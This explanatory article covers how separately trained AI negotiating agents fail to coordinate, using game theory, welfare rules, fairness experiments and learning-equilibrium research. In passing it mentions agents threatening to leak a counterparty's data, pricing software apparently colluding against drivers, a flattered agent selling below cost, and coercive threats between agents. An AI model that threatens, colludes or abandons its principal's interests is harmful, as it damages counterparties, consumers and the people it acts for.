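# Miscoordination between negotiating AI agents trained separately by different companies

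## What changes when each side's negotiator is an AI trained separately?

Miscoordination between negotiating AI agents is a kind of bargaining failure. Two companies each send a software agent to make a deal that would benefit both, but the agents follow incompatible rules, conventions or beliefs. As a result, they reach no deal, or they agree to a contract when a different one would have been better for both sides. This can happen even when each agent is good at its job and faithful to its principal, the company or person it negotiates for. The subject is part of cooperative AI, a research field that studies how AI systems can solve problems of cooperation, and it draws on the much older economic theory of bargaining.

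*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes two principals who each train a machine-learning system to negotiate. Each principal trains its system offline, before the system meets any real counterpart, and without consulting the other. Both then release their systems into a shared environment, such as an online marketplace, where the two systems interact for the first time. The principals have not agreed beforehand on how the agents should divide the gains, who should open, or what counts as a reasonable offer.

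Human negotiators also have different ideas of a fair deal. States that want a treaty and litigants who want to settle out of court often agree that some deal is better than none but disagree about which one. But a human buyer who sees the talks stalling can call head office or invite the other side to lunch. A company that uses an agent has decided how to handle a stall before the first offer arrives, and every copy of the agent will handle it in much the same way. IEEE Spectrum's *Contract negotiation bots could soon be on both sides of the table* cites the supply-chain scholars Remko Van Hoek and Mary Lacity for the figure that one bot can run 2,000 negotiations at once. Two agents with mismatched ideas of a fair deal could therefore fail repeatedly to agree on the same contract, where two people would fail once.

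### One sale and two ways to lose money on it

Suppose a seller can supply a machine part at a cost of 60, and the part is worth 100 to a buyer. Any price between 60 and 100 leaves both better off than no sale. The seller's payoff, or gain, is the price minus 60, and the buyer's is 100 minus the price. At any price, the two payoffs add up to 40, the surplus from trading. If the talks fail, each side gets zero, and these no-deal payoffs are called the disagreement point.

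Each agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing its next action based on what it has seen. Suppose both policies allow plenty of haggling, but the seller's rules out any price below 85 and the buyer's rules out any price above 75. No price satisfies both, so the part goes unsold and the companies lose the whole 40 they could have shared. Either company would have earned 15 by accepting the other's limit.

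Economists call an outcome Pareto-optimal when neither side can be made better off without making the other worse off. Every price from 60 to 100 is Pareto-optimal, because changing the price only moves money between the buyer and the seller. Raising it from 80 to 85, for example, moves 5 from the buyer to the seller. A failed sale is not Pareto-optimal, so the criterion is a reason to agree on a price in this range, but not a reason to prefer one price to another.

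An equilibrium is a set of policies in which no side can gain by changing only its own. A seller's agent that insists on 85 and a buyer's agent that will pay up to 85 form an equilibrium. So does a pair that settles on 75 or any price in between. Stastny and colleagues call a situation a bargaining problem when it has several Pareto-optimal equilibria and the two sides rank them differently. In the failed sale, the seller's agent insists on 85 and the buyer's agent will pay only 75, so each company has built its half of a different equilibrium. This combination is not an equilibrium, because either company would have gained by building a more yielding agent had it known the other's limit. Each company learns that limit too late, if at all.

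The second kind of loss can arise only when there is a second issue to bargain over. Suppose the figures above are for slow delivery, and fast delivery is worth 30 more to the buyer and costs the seller 10 more. The seller's developers have trained its agent to offer fast delivery only to buyers who volunteer a higher price for it. The buyer's developers have trained theirs to ask for fast delivery as a free extra and to drop the request if refused. Each habit would work with a suitable partner, but together they produce a contract for slow delivery at, say, 80.

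| Outcome | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow delivery at 80 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Fast delivery at 95 | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Fast delivery at 105 | 35 | 25 | 60 |

The slow contract wastes 20, and both companies would have preferred either of the fast ones. They would still have had to choose between those two, which would reopen the original dispute over price. The loss is also harder to notice than a failed negotiation, which leaves a gap in the order book, because a signed contract looks like a success to anyone who sees only one side's figures.

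Stastny and colleagues model such encounters as a partially observable stochastic game, in which players act step by step and each sees only part of the situation. Their joint actions and chance determine what happens next and what each player earns. In the experiments, each agent fully knows the other's payoffs. Real companies guard such figures, but the assumption is useful because it rules out ignorance of what the other side wants as a cause of failure.

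### Why good test results do not carry over

A company will normally test its agent before relying on it. The easiest test is self-play, which pairs the agent with the partner it trained with, or with a copy of itself. If the seller's developers train a simulated buyer alongside their agent, the simulated buyer might learn that 85 gets the part and anything less does not. It then pays 85, and every test ends in a deal. The buyer's developers also see a deal in every test, but at 75. Only cross-play, which pairs an agent with a partner that somebody else trained or built, would reveal that the two agents expect different prices, and by assumption the first cross-play happens after release, with real money.

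Separate training would not matter in some games. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. That is why a developer can perfect a poker program in isolation. Games with room for mutual gain offer no such guarantee, because they can have a vast number of good but incompatible solutions. Skill at one solution helps little with a partner trained on another.

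Hammond and colleagues demonstrated the effect in simulated driving. They took two copies of GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old, and trained one further on American rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations without the extra training and in 31 of 40 with it. Neither driver cares which side they use as long as both use the same one, so the result doesn't show how models would bargain over a surplus. It does isolate the effect of training, because the pair did far worse after each model learned a convention that works when everyone follows it.

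### What "offline" means for a language model

The 2021 experiments used small learning systems, but a negotiating agent today is more likely to run on a large language model. The developer fixes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before release. The word "offline" can mislead here, because an agent with frozen weights can still respond to its counterpart. In the formal model, a policy takes the whole history of the encounter as its input, so the agent can read the last message, ask why the buyer is in a hurry, concede a little or propose a trade.

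An agent's offers change during a negotiation, but the way it responds stays fixed. A seller's agent might open at 95 and come down by 2 whenever the buyer comes up by 2, while a buyer's agent opens at 65 and does the reverse. After five rounds of matching concessions, they reach 85 and 75. If those are the limits their companies gave them, the talks end without a deal. Each agent's limit and its habits for dealing with a deadlock come from its training and its company's written instructions, and the other company did not help shape either.

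Agents can be trained separately and offline to varying degrees. Some change between encounters. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that the system at the shipping company Maersk got better prices after more rounds with a particular supplier. Two companies may well also rent the same underlying model. Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems derived from a common base may find it easier to reason about one another, which should help with conventions such as who speaks first. It would not help with the part in the warehouse if one copy has orders to stop at 85 and the other at 75.

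### Neighbouring failures

A bad outcome for two companies can have causes other than miscoordination, and these need different remedies. The most familiar is misalignment, in which an agent does not act on its principal's values and preferences. For example, a seller's agent is misaligned if it lets a flattering buyer talk it into a price of 55, which is below cost. Its developers can find the fault by examining that agent alone. By contrast, the agent that holds out for 85 may be doing exactly what its company wants, and it would have earned 25 with a different partner. Hammond and colleagues argue that even capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives can together produce disastrous results.

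Hammond and colleagues sort failures under three headings, based on whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives overlap. They mostly reserve "miscoordination" for agents with the same, or nearly the same, objective, like the two drivers. They use "conflict" for cases where objectives differ and the agents miss a Pareto-optimal outcome, which include lawsuits, overfishing and war as well as failed bargains. The lost sale at 85 against 75 is therefore a conflict, though a newcomer might expect it to be called miscoordination.

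Yet the heading covers two things that a company would want to distinguish. One is deliberate conflict, in which a side inflicts or risks a loss on purpose. For example, a seller might cut off supply to frighten a buyer into better terms next year, or an agent might threaten to leak the other side's data. The other is a loss that nobody wanted, which happened because the agents' rules were incompatible. The wider sense of "miscoordination" fits this second case. Stastny and colleagues describe a bargaining problem as a coordination problem with mixed motives, because the parties share an interest in reaching a good outcome but disagree about which one. Hammond and colleagues themselves refer at one point to miscoordination in mixed-motive settings. The distinction is not always clear, because a company may instruct its agent to be stubborn knowing that some deals will fail. That company has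 accepted a risk of miscoordination to get better prices, but it does not want any particular deal to fail.

Collusion, the remaining heading, is cooperation that outsiders have reason to oppose. After German petrol stations began adopting adaptive pricing software in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations, according to research that Hammond and colleagues summarise. The sellers' systems apparently coordinated at drivers' expense.

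### Where companies use negotiating agents in 2026

Commercial use of AI on one side of a negotiation is well established. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone all run AI negotiators at scale and sign binding terms through them, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). The software's authority varies. Revilla and Saenz report that Walmart's system settles replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval, while at Maersk a human expert approves the final agreement. The other party is typically a small supplier. In IEEE Spectrum's account of Pactum's system, a chatbot sends the vendor perhaps three sets of terms within limits the client has chosen, and the vendor either accepts one or continues negotiating.

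Negotiations with agents on both sides are newer and much rarer. *The Two-Sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement* (Holland, 2026) gives figures from Keelvar, the sourcing-software company that Holland founded and runs. The first such negotiations on its platform took place in December 2025, when there were 74. In July 2026 there were 1,420, roughly 8% of that month's sourcing events, though July was exceptional, with nearly three times as many as June. The count includes any event that a buyer's agent ran and in which at least one supplier's agent bid. Holland, whose company sells the product, expects the share to pass half by the end of 2027.

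These events are also a mild version of the problem. They are concentrated in freight, parcels, packaging and other categories where a formula sets the price. Suppliers enter their pricing logic into Keelvar's own bidding tool, and the agents then respond to automated rounds of feedback. Because one platform supplies the procedure for both sides, it prevents many of the mismatches that could arise if each side followed its own conventions. Two language models bargaining freely over price, delivery and liability would not have that shared procedure.

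Survey evidence also suggests that few negotiations have an AI agent on each side. Deloitte's *Agentic commerce*, which draws on 2026 research among more than 1,000 US buyers and suppliers, reports that nearly 40% of business buyers use AI agents in purchasing and 24% of suppliers use them in sales. Many of these agents compare products or review contracts but don't negotiate. Even if they all negotiated, and buyers met suppliers at random, only about one pair in ten would have an agent on each side. Deloitte treats direct dealing between different firms' agents as a future end state.

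Consumer bargaining is at a similar stage. *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, December 2026) gives the example of a personal assistant that contacts three car dealers and talks to their sales agents, but still places it in the "near future". In *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, the legal scholars Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) propose having agents negotiate access, attribution and payment for creative works on behalf of authors and users. They list miscoordination, conflict and collusion among the ways such a market could fail.

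## Why can two agents that both want a deal end up with none?

Two agents can both want a deal but aim for different ones. How much this matters depends on the payoffs, and Stastny and colleagues compare three small games to show why. In each, two players choose between two options at the same time, without talking, and get nothing unless their choices match. Two of the games are versions of Bach or Stravinsky, a textbook example in which two friends want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Each pair of numbers gives the Bach fan's payoff first, then the Stravinsky fan's.

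| | Pure coordination | Symmetric bargaining problem | Asymmetric bargaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 4, 1 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |
| They choose differently | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In pure coordination, neither friend minds which concert they attend, so they only have to pick the same one. The drivers trained on American and Indian rules had this kind of problem. The friends can still end up at different concerts, but neither gives anything up by going along with the other's choice.

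The bargaining problems add a conflict of interest. In the symmetric version, if the friends go together, each gets 3 at their favourite concert and 2 at the other. If both can see the same fair coin and go to Bach on heads and Stravinsky on tails, they always meet, and each averages 2.5. Neither gains by ignoring the coin. If it lands heads and the Bach fan goes to Bach, the Stravinsky fan gets 2 by following and 0 by going to Stravinsky alone. Game theorists call this arrangement a correlated equilibrium. It needs a shared coin, because friends who each tossed their own would meet only half the time and average 1.25.

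The coin works well here because the game is symmetric. Any pair of payoffs the friends can reach, they can also reach with the names swapped, so any argument for favouring one friend equally supports favouring the other. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal points" for options that stand out so clearly that each side expects the other to choose them. An even chance is an obvious focal point in this game. A company could still train its agent to hold out for 3, but Stastny and colleagues assume that companies will be more reasonable than that.

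Haggling over the price of the machine part is also symmetric. The buyer and seller can split the surplus of 40 however they like, and an equal split, at a price of 80, stands out. A seller's agent that insists on 85 needs a reason for taking more than half.

### The asymmetric game

In the asymmetric game, the Bach fan gets 4 from Bach and 2 from Stravinsky, while the Stravinsky fan gets 1 from Bach and 2 from Stravinsky. Either concert is a reasonable choice, because Bach produces the larger total, 5 rather than 4, while Stravinsky gives both friends the same payoff and leaves the worse-off friend with 2 instead of 1.

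They could also mix the two, with a weighted coin or by taking turns over many concerts. If they go to Bach a fraction *q* of the time, the Bach fan averages 2 + 2*q* and the Stravinsky fan averages 2 − *q*. Four well-known rules for choosing an outcome then give three different answers:

- The utilitarian rule maximises the total, 4 + *q*. The total is largest when *q* is 1, so the friends always go to Bach.
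- The egalitarian rule maximises the smaller payoff, 2 − *q*. That is largest when *q* is 0, so they always go to Stravinsky.
- The Nash rule, from the mathematician John Nash, maximises the product of the payoffs, (2 + 2*q*)(2 − *q*). The product is 4 at either concert alone and peaks at 4.5 when *q* is one half, which gives the friends 3 and 1.5.
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same proportion of the best it could hope for. The best possible payoffs are 4 and 2, and an even mixture gives each friend three quarters of theirs, so this rule also picks 3 and 1.5.

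A fair coin is therefore still a reasonable answer, but no longer the only one. If one agent follows the utilitarian rule and the other the egalitarian rule, they choose different concerts every time and get nothing, regardless of which agent has which rule. If the Bach fan's agent is egalitarian and the Stravinsky fan's agent is utilitarian, each goes to the concert the other side prefers and they still never meet, so this kind of failure doesn't require greed.

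The game also has an equilibrium in which each friend chooses at random. The Bach fan chooses Bach two thirds of the time, which leaves the Stravinsky fan indifferent between a two-thirds chance of 1 from choosing Bach and a one-third chance of 2 from choosing Stravinsky. The Stravinsky fan likewise chooses Stravinsky two thirds of the time, so the Bach fan is indifferent between a one-third chance of 4 from choosing Bach and a two-thirds chance of 2 from choosing Stravinsky. Neither can gain by changing their own odds. They end up at different concerts five times in nine, four times because each chose their own favourite and once because each chose the other's. The Bach fan averages 4/3 and the Stravinsky fan 2/3. Both would do better if they reliably attended either concert together.

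Side payments could remove much of the difficulty. If the friends went to Bach and the Bach fan paid the other 1.5, each would have 2.5, which beats Stravinsky for both. McAdams (1998), reviewing experimental work in law and economics, describes a test by Harrison and McKee in which one person in each pair could pick from a list of paired payoffs. None of 12 choices produced the largest total without side payments, but 15 of 17 did with them. The asymmetric game therefore models an ordinary sale less well than it models deals in which money cannot easily change hands, such as two firms choosing a shared technical standard. Even when payments are possible, the parties still have to agree on the amount.

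### Four rules and their axioms

Each of the four rules is based on a welfare function, a formula that scores outcomes for both sides together. In the formulas below, V₁ and V₂ are the two sides' payoffs, d₁ and d₂ are what they get if bargaining fails, and M₁ and M₂ are the highest payoffs each could get. In the concert games, d₁ and d₂ are zero. Stastny and colleagues restrict the egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules to Pareto-optimal outcomes; the other two formulas lead to such outcomes anyway.

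| Rule | What it does | Choice in the asymmetric game |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Maximises V₁ + V₂ | 4, 1 |
| Egalitarian | Maximises the smaller of V₁ − d₁ and V₂ − d₂ | 2, 2 |
| Nash | Maximises (V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂) | 3, 1.5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Minimises the gap between (V₁ − d₁)/(V₂ − d₂) and (M₁ − d₁)/(M₂ − d₂) | 3, 1.5 |

Economists compare such rules by the axioms they satisfy, which are general properties that a good rule ought to have. One axiom is impartiality, which means that swapping the names of the two sides should not change how good an outcome is. All four rules satisfy it, but they differ on three others, which small changes to the asymmetric game can illustrate.

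Invariance to rescaling means that the choice shouldn't depend on the units in which each side counts its payoffs. If we multiply all the Stravinsky fan's payoffs by five, Bach is worth 4 to the Bach fan and 5 to the Stravinsky fan, and Stravinsky is worth 2 and 10. The utilitarian rule then switches to Stravinsky and the egalitarian rule switches to Bach, although neither friend's tastes have changed. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules still pick the even mixture. The usual argument for this axiom is that nobody can compare one person's satisfaction with another's. That argument is weaker for companies that both count profits in dollars, although a small supplier might reply that a dollar matters more to it than to Walmart.

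Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that removing options nobody would have chosen leave the choice unchanged. Suppose the friends can no longer go to Bach more than half the time. The even mixture is still available, and the Nash rule still selects it. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule now gives the Bach fan about 2.57 and the other friend about 1.71, because the Bach fan's best possible payoff has fallen from 4 to 3.

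Resource monotonicity means that neither side should lose when an outcome becomes more valuable. If the Bach concert becomes worth 6 to the Bach fan instead of 4 and nothing else changes, the friends go to Bach three quarters of the time under the Nash rule, and the Stravinsky fan's average drops from 1.5 to 1.25. The utilitarian rule can fail in the same way. If Bach were worth only 2.5 to its fan, that rule would pick Stravinsky. Raising the value to 4 would make it pick Bach, and the Stravinsky fan would get 1 less. The egalitarian rule gives each friend 2 in all of these cases.

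The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is not resource monotonic, although Stastny and colleagues credit it with that property as well. When Bach's value to its fan rises from 4 to 6, the rule reduces the Stravinsky fan's average payoff from 1.5 to about 1.43. The rule does satisfy a narrower condition, that a side whose opportunities improve does not lose if the other side's best possible payoff stays the same.

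| Rule | Impartiality | Invariance to rescaling | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Resource monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Egalitarian | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nash | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Yes | Yes | No | Narrower version only |

*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, explains that the Nash rule is the only Pareto-optimal rule that satisfies the first three axioms, provided the parties can mix outcomes freely. It fails the fourth, so every rule lacks at least one of these properties. The draft describes the experimental evidence on which rule people prefer as inconclusive.

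### What the rules exclude

Some Pareto-optimal outcomes are less reasonable to insist on than others. Stastny and colleagues consider a more lopsided game with two Pareto-optimal equilibria, one paying the first player 15 and the second 10, and the other paying them 1 and 11. If the second player insists on the latter, it is demanding that the first give up 14 so that it can gain 1.

No impartial rule would prefer (1, 11) to (15, 10). An impartial rule must rank (1, 11) and (11, 1) equally, and (15, 10) must rank above both because it is better than (11, 1) for both sides. This argument doesn't settle the choice between (4, 1) and (2, 2), because neither pair is better for both sides, even if the numbers in one are swapped. Even an egalitarian who used a coin weighted to equalise the two sides' average payoffs would pick (1, 11) over (15, 10) only a third of the time.

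Two companies that accept impartiality can therefore rule out many demands before they build anything, but several defensible ones may remain. Stastny and colleagues use the term normative disagreement for cases where agents have incompatible rules for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes, such as when principals separately train them on inconsistent welfare functions. Different rules can sometimes be compatible. In the asymmetric game, an agent that follows the Nash rule and one that follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would want the same mixture.

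Stastny and colleagues formally define a norm as a rule for how to behave, how to tell when the other side has deviated, and how to respond. If the friends play the asymmetric game repeatedly, one possible norm is to always choose Bach, even after the other side deviates, and another is to do the same with Stravinsky. If one agent follows the Bach norm and the other follows the Stravinsky norm, they could go to separate concerts indefinitely, each taking the other to be at fault.

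### What people consider fair

Human bargaining offers some evidence of how widely ideas of fairness vary and what happens when they clash, much of it from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Henrich (2000) explains that with $20 to divide in whole dollars, if both players are purely self-interested, the proposer should offer $1 and the responder should accept. In industrial societies, however, the most common offer is half, the average is between 40% and 50%, and responders often refuse low offers.

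Most of those results came from university students, so a team of anthropologists and economists ran the game in small-scale societies around the world for *Economic man in cross-cultural perspective*. Average offers varied widely. Among the Machiguenga of Peru they were 26% of the sum, and responders refused only 1 offer in 21. In the larger camps of the Hadza in Tanzania the average was 40%, and responders refused 5 of 26 offers, including 4 of the 5 low ones. Refusals differed even where average offers were almost the same. The Tsimane of Bolivia offered 37% on average and refused no offers, while the Gnau of Papua New Guinea offered 38% and refused 10 of 25.

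The players faced partners from their own community, so the results resemble self-play and do not show what would have happened if a Tsimane proposer had met a Gnau responder. They suggest, though, that the success rate of an offer of a given size depends on local expectations, which a proposer trained elsewhere would not know.

Ideas of fairness can also shift within one society. McAdams describes experiments by Hoffman and Spitzer in which pairs of students bargained face to face over a sum of money, and one member of each pair could choose the outcome if talks failed. When the researchers assigned that power by chance or a simple game, without comment, 61% of pairs divided the money almost equally. When they gave it to the winner of a game and said that the winner had earned it, only 32% did. More than 90% of the bargains still reached the largest possible total. Saying that the winner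 had earned the power changed the division without preventing agreement, perhaps because both people had heard the same explanation.

Agreement is harder when each side forms its own view of the case. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer studied this with a lawsuit over a road accident. Autor's lecture slides, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), describe the design. A motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. Both participants in each pair read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew the other had read them. Each then privately wrote down what they thought was a fair settlement and guessed what a judge had awarded, with a bonus if the guess was within $5,000.

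The pair had 30 minutes to settle, with every $10,000 in the case worth $1 in real money. Every five minutes they submitted offers at the same time, and each failure to agree cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 took effect and each side owed $25,000 in fees. The plaintiff would then keep $5,560 and the defendant would lose $55,560. Any immediate settlement between those figures would have been better for both.

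The researchers varied only when students learned their roles. McAdams reports that 94% of pairs settled when students read the testimony before learning which side they were on, compared with 72% when they knew their roles before reading. The two sides disagreed about what was fair and what the judge would do only when they had known their roles while reading. In an earlier version, in which everyone knew their role from the start, plaintiffs' idea of a fair settlement averaged $17,709 higher than defendants'.

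Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment over computers in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. Knowing one's role first again reduced settlements, but by much less, and their statistical comparison with the original favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They still judged the replication a success, because the effect was in the same direction and because people's tendency to weigh the legal arguments in their own favour accounted for the drop in settlements. Given the smaller effect in the replication, the original gap between 94% and 72% is probably a high estimate.

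Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, used the same lawsuit with 49 pairs of business students. In the ordinary version, 35% of pairs failed to settle. When both sides first had to list the weaknesses of their own case, 4% failed, and the average gap between their predictions of the award shrank from $21,783 to $4,676. In earlier work, warning people about the bias had not helped, because they expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, also found the bias in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

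A company that builds a selling agent is like the students who knew their role before they read the case, because its staff know they are the seller when they choose training examples and write instructions. In the machine part example, suppose both companies sincerely want to split the surplus equally. The seller's staff think 10 of overheads should count towards the cost, which makes it 70 and puts the midpoint at 85. The buyer's staff think 10 for installation should come off the value, which makes it 90 and puts the midpoint at 75. Each agent then holds out for what its builders consider an even split. The experiments tested people, so they don't show that a language model would develop this bias by itself, but the people who instruct it could pass on theirs.

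### Why not accept any deal better than none?

Standard theory seems to imply that only an irrational agent would let such a disagreement ruin a profitable deal. The part is worth 100 to the buyer, so its agent should accept 85, or even 99, if the alternative is nothing. In the bargaining model that Autor presents, the two sides take turns making offers, and the surplus shrinks by a constant factor with each round of delay. If that factor is 0.9 and the seller opens, the seller should ask for 1/1.9 of the surplus, or about 21 of the 40, which makes the price about 81. The buyer should accept at once, because a counter-offer would bring it no more.

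This result holds only if both sides know how much they lose by delaying, and each is sure that the other will reason in the same way and accept whatever that reasoning recommends. Separately trained agents can't be sure of this about each other. People also don't seem to decide simply by comparing a deal with no deal. McAdams reports that in the earlier lawsuit experiment, changing the size of the legal costs made no significant difference to how often pairs settled.

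Agents also have a strategic reason to refuse. If the seller knows that the buyer's agent will accept any price below 100, the seller can ask for 99 and take nearly the whole surplus. The buyer's company might do better with an agent that turns down such offers, even though each refusal, taken alone, loses money.

Schelling made the argument in 1956 with an example that Stastny and colleagues quote in their draft. A board of directors authorises an agent to buy a house for $16,000 and "not a cent more". The directors cannot meet again for several months, and the agent cannot exceed the limit. If the seller learns all this, the buyer "wins", because the seller must choose between $16,000 and no sale. The agent has bargaining power because it cannot offer more. Schelling adds that if the seller has already made a binding commitment to $19,000, no sale takes place and neither negotiator can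 change that.

A trained agent can easily be in the position of Schelling's buyer, because its company fixed its policy before the talks began. But a commitment works as a bargaining tactic only if the other side learns of it in time to adapt. Companies that build their agents separately may each commit before they can learn what the other has done.

This can happen without either side making a mistake. Suppose the two friends in the asymmetric game must each send an agent committed to one concert, and each thinks the other's agent is equally likely to go to either. For the Bach fan, sending an agent to Bach is worth 2 on average and sending it to Stravinsky is worth 1. For the Stravinsky fan, Stravinsky is worth 1 on average and Bach is worth one half. Each therefore sends an agent to their own favourite, and the agents miss each other. To prefer giving way, either friend would have to be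 more than two-thirds sure that the other's agent was going to the other's favourite concert.

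## Can agents still fail if their companies agree on what is fair?

Even if two companies agree in advance on a fair rule, such as an equal split of the gains, their agents can still fail to coordinate because each company builds its agent alone. The agents may carry out the rule in incompatible ways or disagree about the facts they apply it to. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, calls the first the equilibrium selection problem and the second the prior selection problem.

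### Choosing an agent is a move in a game

Clifton treats the companies as players in a game where each deploys an agent at the same time. This is each company's only move, and the agents then act for the companies indefinitely. Each agent's policy is a learning algorithm, written σ. If two companies deploy σ₁ and σ₂, their long-run payoffs are V₁(σ₁, σ₂) and V₂(σ₁, σ₂). The model assumes that each agent pursues exactly what its company values, so the results don't depend on misalignment.

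A pair of agents is a learning equilibrium if neither company could have earned more by deploying a different agent against the one it faces. That is, V₁(σ₁, σ₂) ≥ V₁(σ′, σ₂) for every alternative σ′, and likewise for the second company. Ideally, the pair would also maximise the agreed welfare function. The companies would then not need a court to enforce their agreement, because neither would gain by secretly building a different agent.

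The idea goes back to *Efficient learning equilibrium* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2004). Earlier research had mostly asked whether a learning rule leads to an equilibrium when every player uses it. That makes sense for people, who are built much alike, but Brafman and Tennenholtz saw no reason to expect different designers to choose the same algorithm. They argued that choosing an algorithm is itself a move in a game between designers, so the algorithms should be in equilibrium too.

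Even when agents have reached an equilibrium with each other, a company can still gain by changing what it tells its agent. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) gives an example with two firms that make the same product. The market price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs ½ to make. Each firm tells its agent a cost, and the agents adjust output over many rounds until it settles. If both firms tell the truth, each makes a profit of 1/36. But if one firm claims a cost of 3/8, its agent produces more, the rival's agent learns to produce less, and the first firm's true profit rises to 1/32. The rival can do the same. When both claim a cost of 2/5, neither can gain by changing its report, but each earns only 1/50.

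Both agents in this example respond sensibly to each other, given what their companies told them. A company that has agreed to a fair division may therefore still be tempted to misinform its own agent. This is one reason to apply the equilibrium condition to the companies' choices, as Clifton does.

### One rule, several ways to follow it

When agents meet repeatedly, there are usually many pairs of agents that maximise the agreed welfare function, so companies that each work out their half alone may choose halves of different pairs. Results known as the folk theorems imply that almost any division can be an equilibrium of a repeated game, as long as each side averages at least what it could guarantee itself without the other's cooperation. The players follow a pattern of actions that produces the division, and each threatens a long punishment if the other departs from it.

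Clifton illustrates this with a lopsided version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The payoffs below match the averages in the post.

| | First driver | Second driver |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first driver swerves | −1.5 | 2 |
| Only the second driver swerves | 5 | −1 |
| Neither swerves | Worst outcome | Worst outcome |

The first driver can guarantee itself at least −1.5 by always swerving, and the second can guarantee itself at least −1. One natural arrangement is to take turns swerving, which gives the first driver an average of 1.75 and the second 0.5. Another is to equalise their averages by having the first driver swerve 12 times for every 7 times the second does, which gives each 17/19, or about 0.9. The second driver might demand still more, arguing that it can hurt the first driver more than the first can hurt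 it.

Suppose both companies agree on equal averages, and both work out the 12-to-7 ratio correctly. The ratio doesn't determine who goes straight first. The first company trains its agent to go straight for seven rounds and then swerve for twelve. The second trains its agent to go straight for twelve rounds and then swerve for seven. Each agent would do well against the partner it trained with, but when they meet, neither swerves in the first seven rounds.

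Punishments can make miscoordination much worse. Each company has a good reason to include them, because an agent that never swerved could easily exploit one that never punished. But after the first crash, each agent may blame the other, as in the repeated concert game, and refuse to swerve for a long time.

Brafman and Tennenholtz faced the same problem when they proved that learning equilibria exist. Their agents first try every combination of actions, so that both learn the payoffs. They then compute an equilibrium and follow it, and if either deviates, the other drives its payoff down. If the game has several equilibria, the agents pick one with a "shared selection algorithm". The proof relies on the designers having already coordinated on that algorithm, which separate companies would not have done.

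Agents that keep learning after release might reach the same equilibrium. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, analyse agents that form a belief about the other players' policies, respond to it almost optimally, and test it against what they observe. An agent replaces a belief that fails the test. It also sometimes replaces one that passes, more often when its payoff is low. The worst-off agent is therefore the most likely to disrupt the current arrangement, and in the long run play settles close to the equilibria that maximise the smallest payoff.

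So a learning rule can select an equilibrium without agreement on which one to play. But Wang and Wu's result requires all the agents to learn in this way, and it describes their behaviour in the long run, as exploration and testing errors become vanishingly rare. The companies would also have to agree on how strongly low payoffs prompt an agent to explore, because a company can steer play towards equilibria with higher payoffs for itself by making its own agent respond more strongly.

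### When agents start from different estimates

To apply an agreed rule, the agents also need to agree on the facts. The machine part went unsold when both companies wanted an equal split but measured the surplus differently. The same can happen when only the seller knows its cost and the buyer's agent has to estimate it.

Game theorists usually handle facts that only one side knows by assuming a common prior, which is a shared starting estimate of those facts. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each player has a plan for every version of itself that might exist, such as a low-cost seller and a high-cost seller. Each plan is the best available, given the other player's plans and the common prior. Clifton objects that companies working separately have no particular reason to give their agents the same prior, or to know what prior the other side's agent has.

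Clifton illustrates a possible result with an example in which one agent, the threatener, demands resources from another, the target, and threatens serious damage if the target refuses. Some threateners are committed to carrying out the threat and others are bluffing, but the target can't tell which kind it faces. Both agents fare worst if the threat is carried out.

To put numbers on Clifton's algebraic example, suppose the target would lose 20 by giving in and 100 if the threat were carried out. If the target thinks the threat is real with probability *p*, it expects to lose 100*p* by refusing, so it gives in only if *p* is above 0.2. A threatener that can commit itself to the threat does so only if it expects the target to give in, so its decision depends on its estimate of the target's *p*.

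| Threatener's guess at the target's estimate | Target's actual estimate | What a threatener able to bind itself does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Threatens | Target gives in and loses 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Does not threaten | No loss |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | Does not threaten | No loss |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | Threatens | Target refuses and loses 100 |

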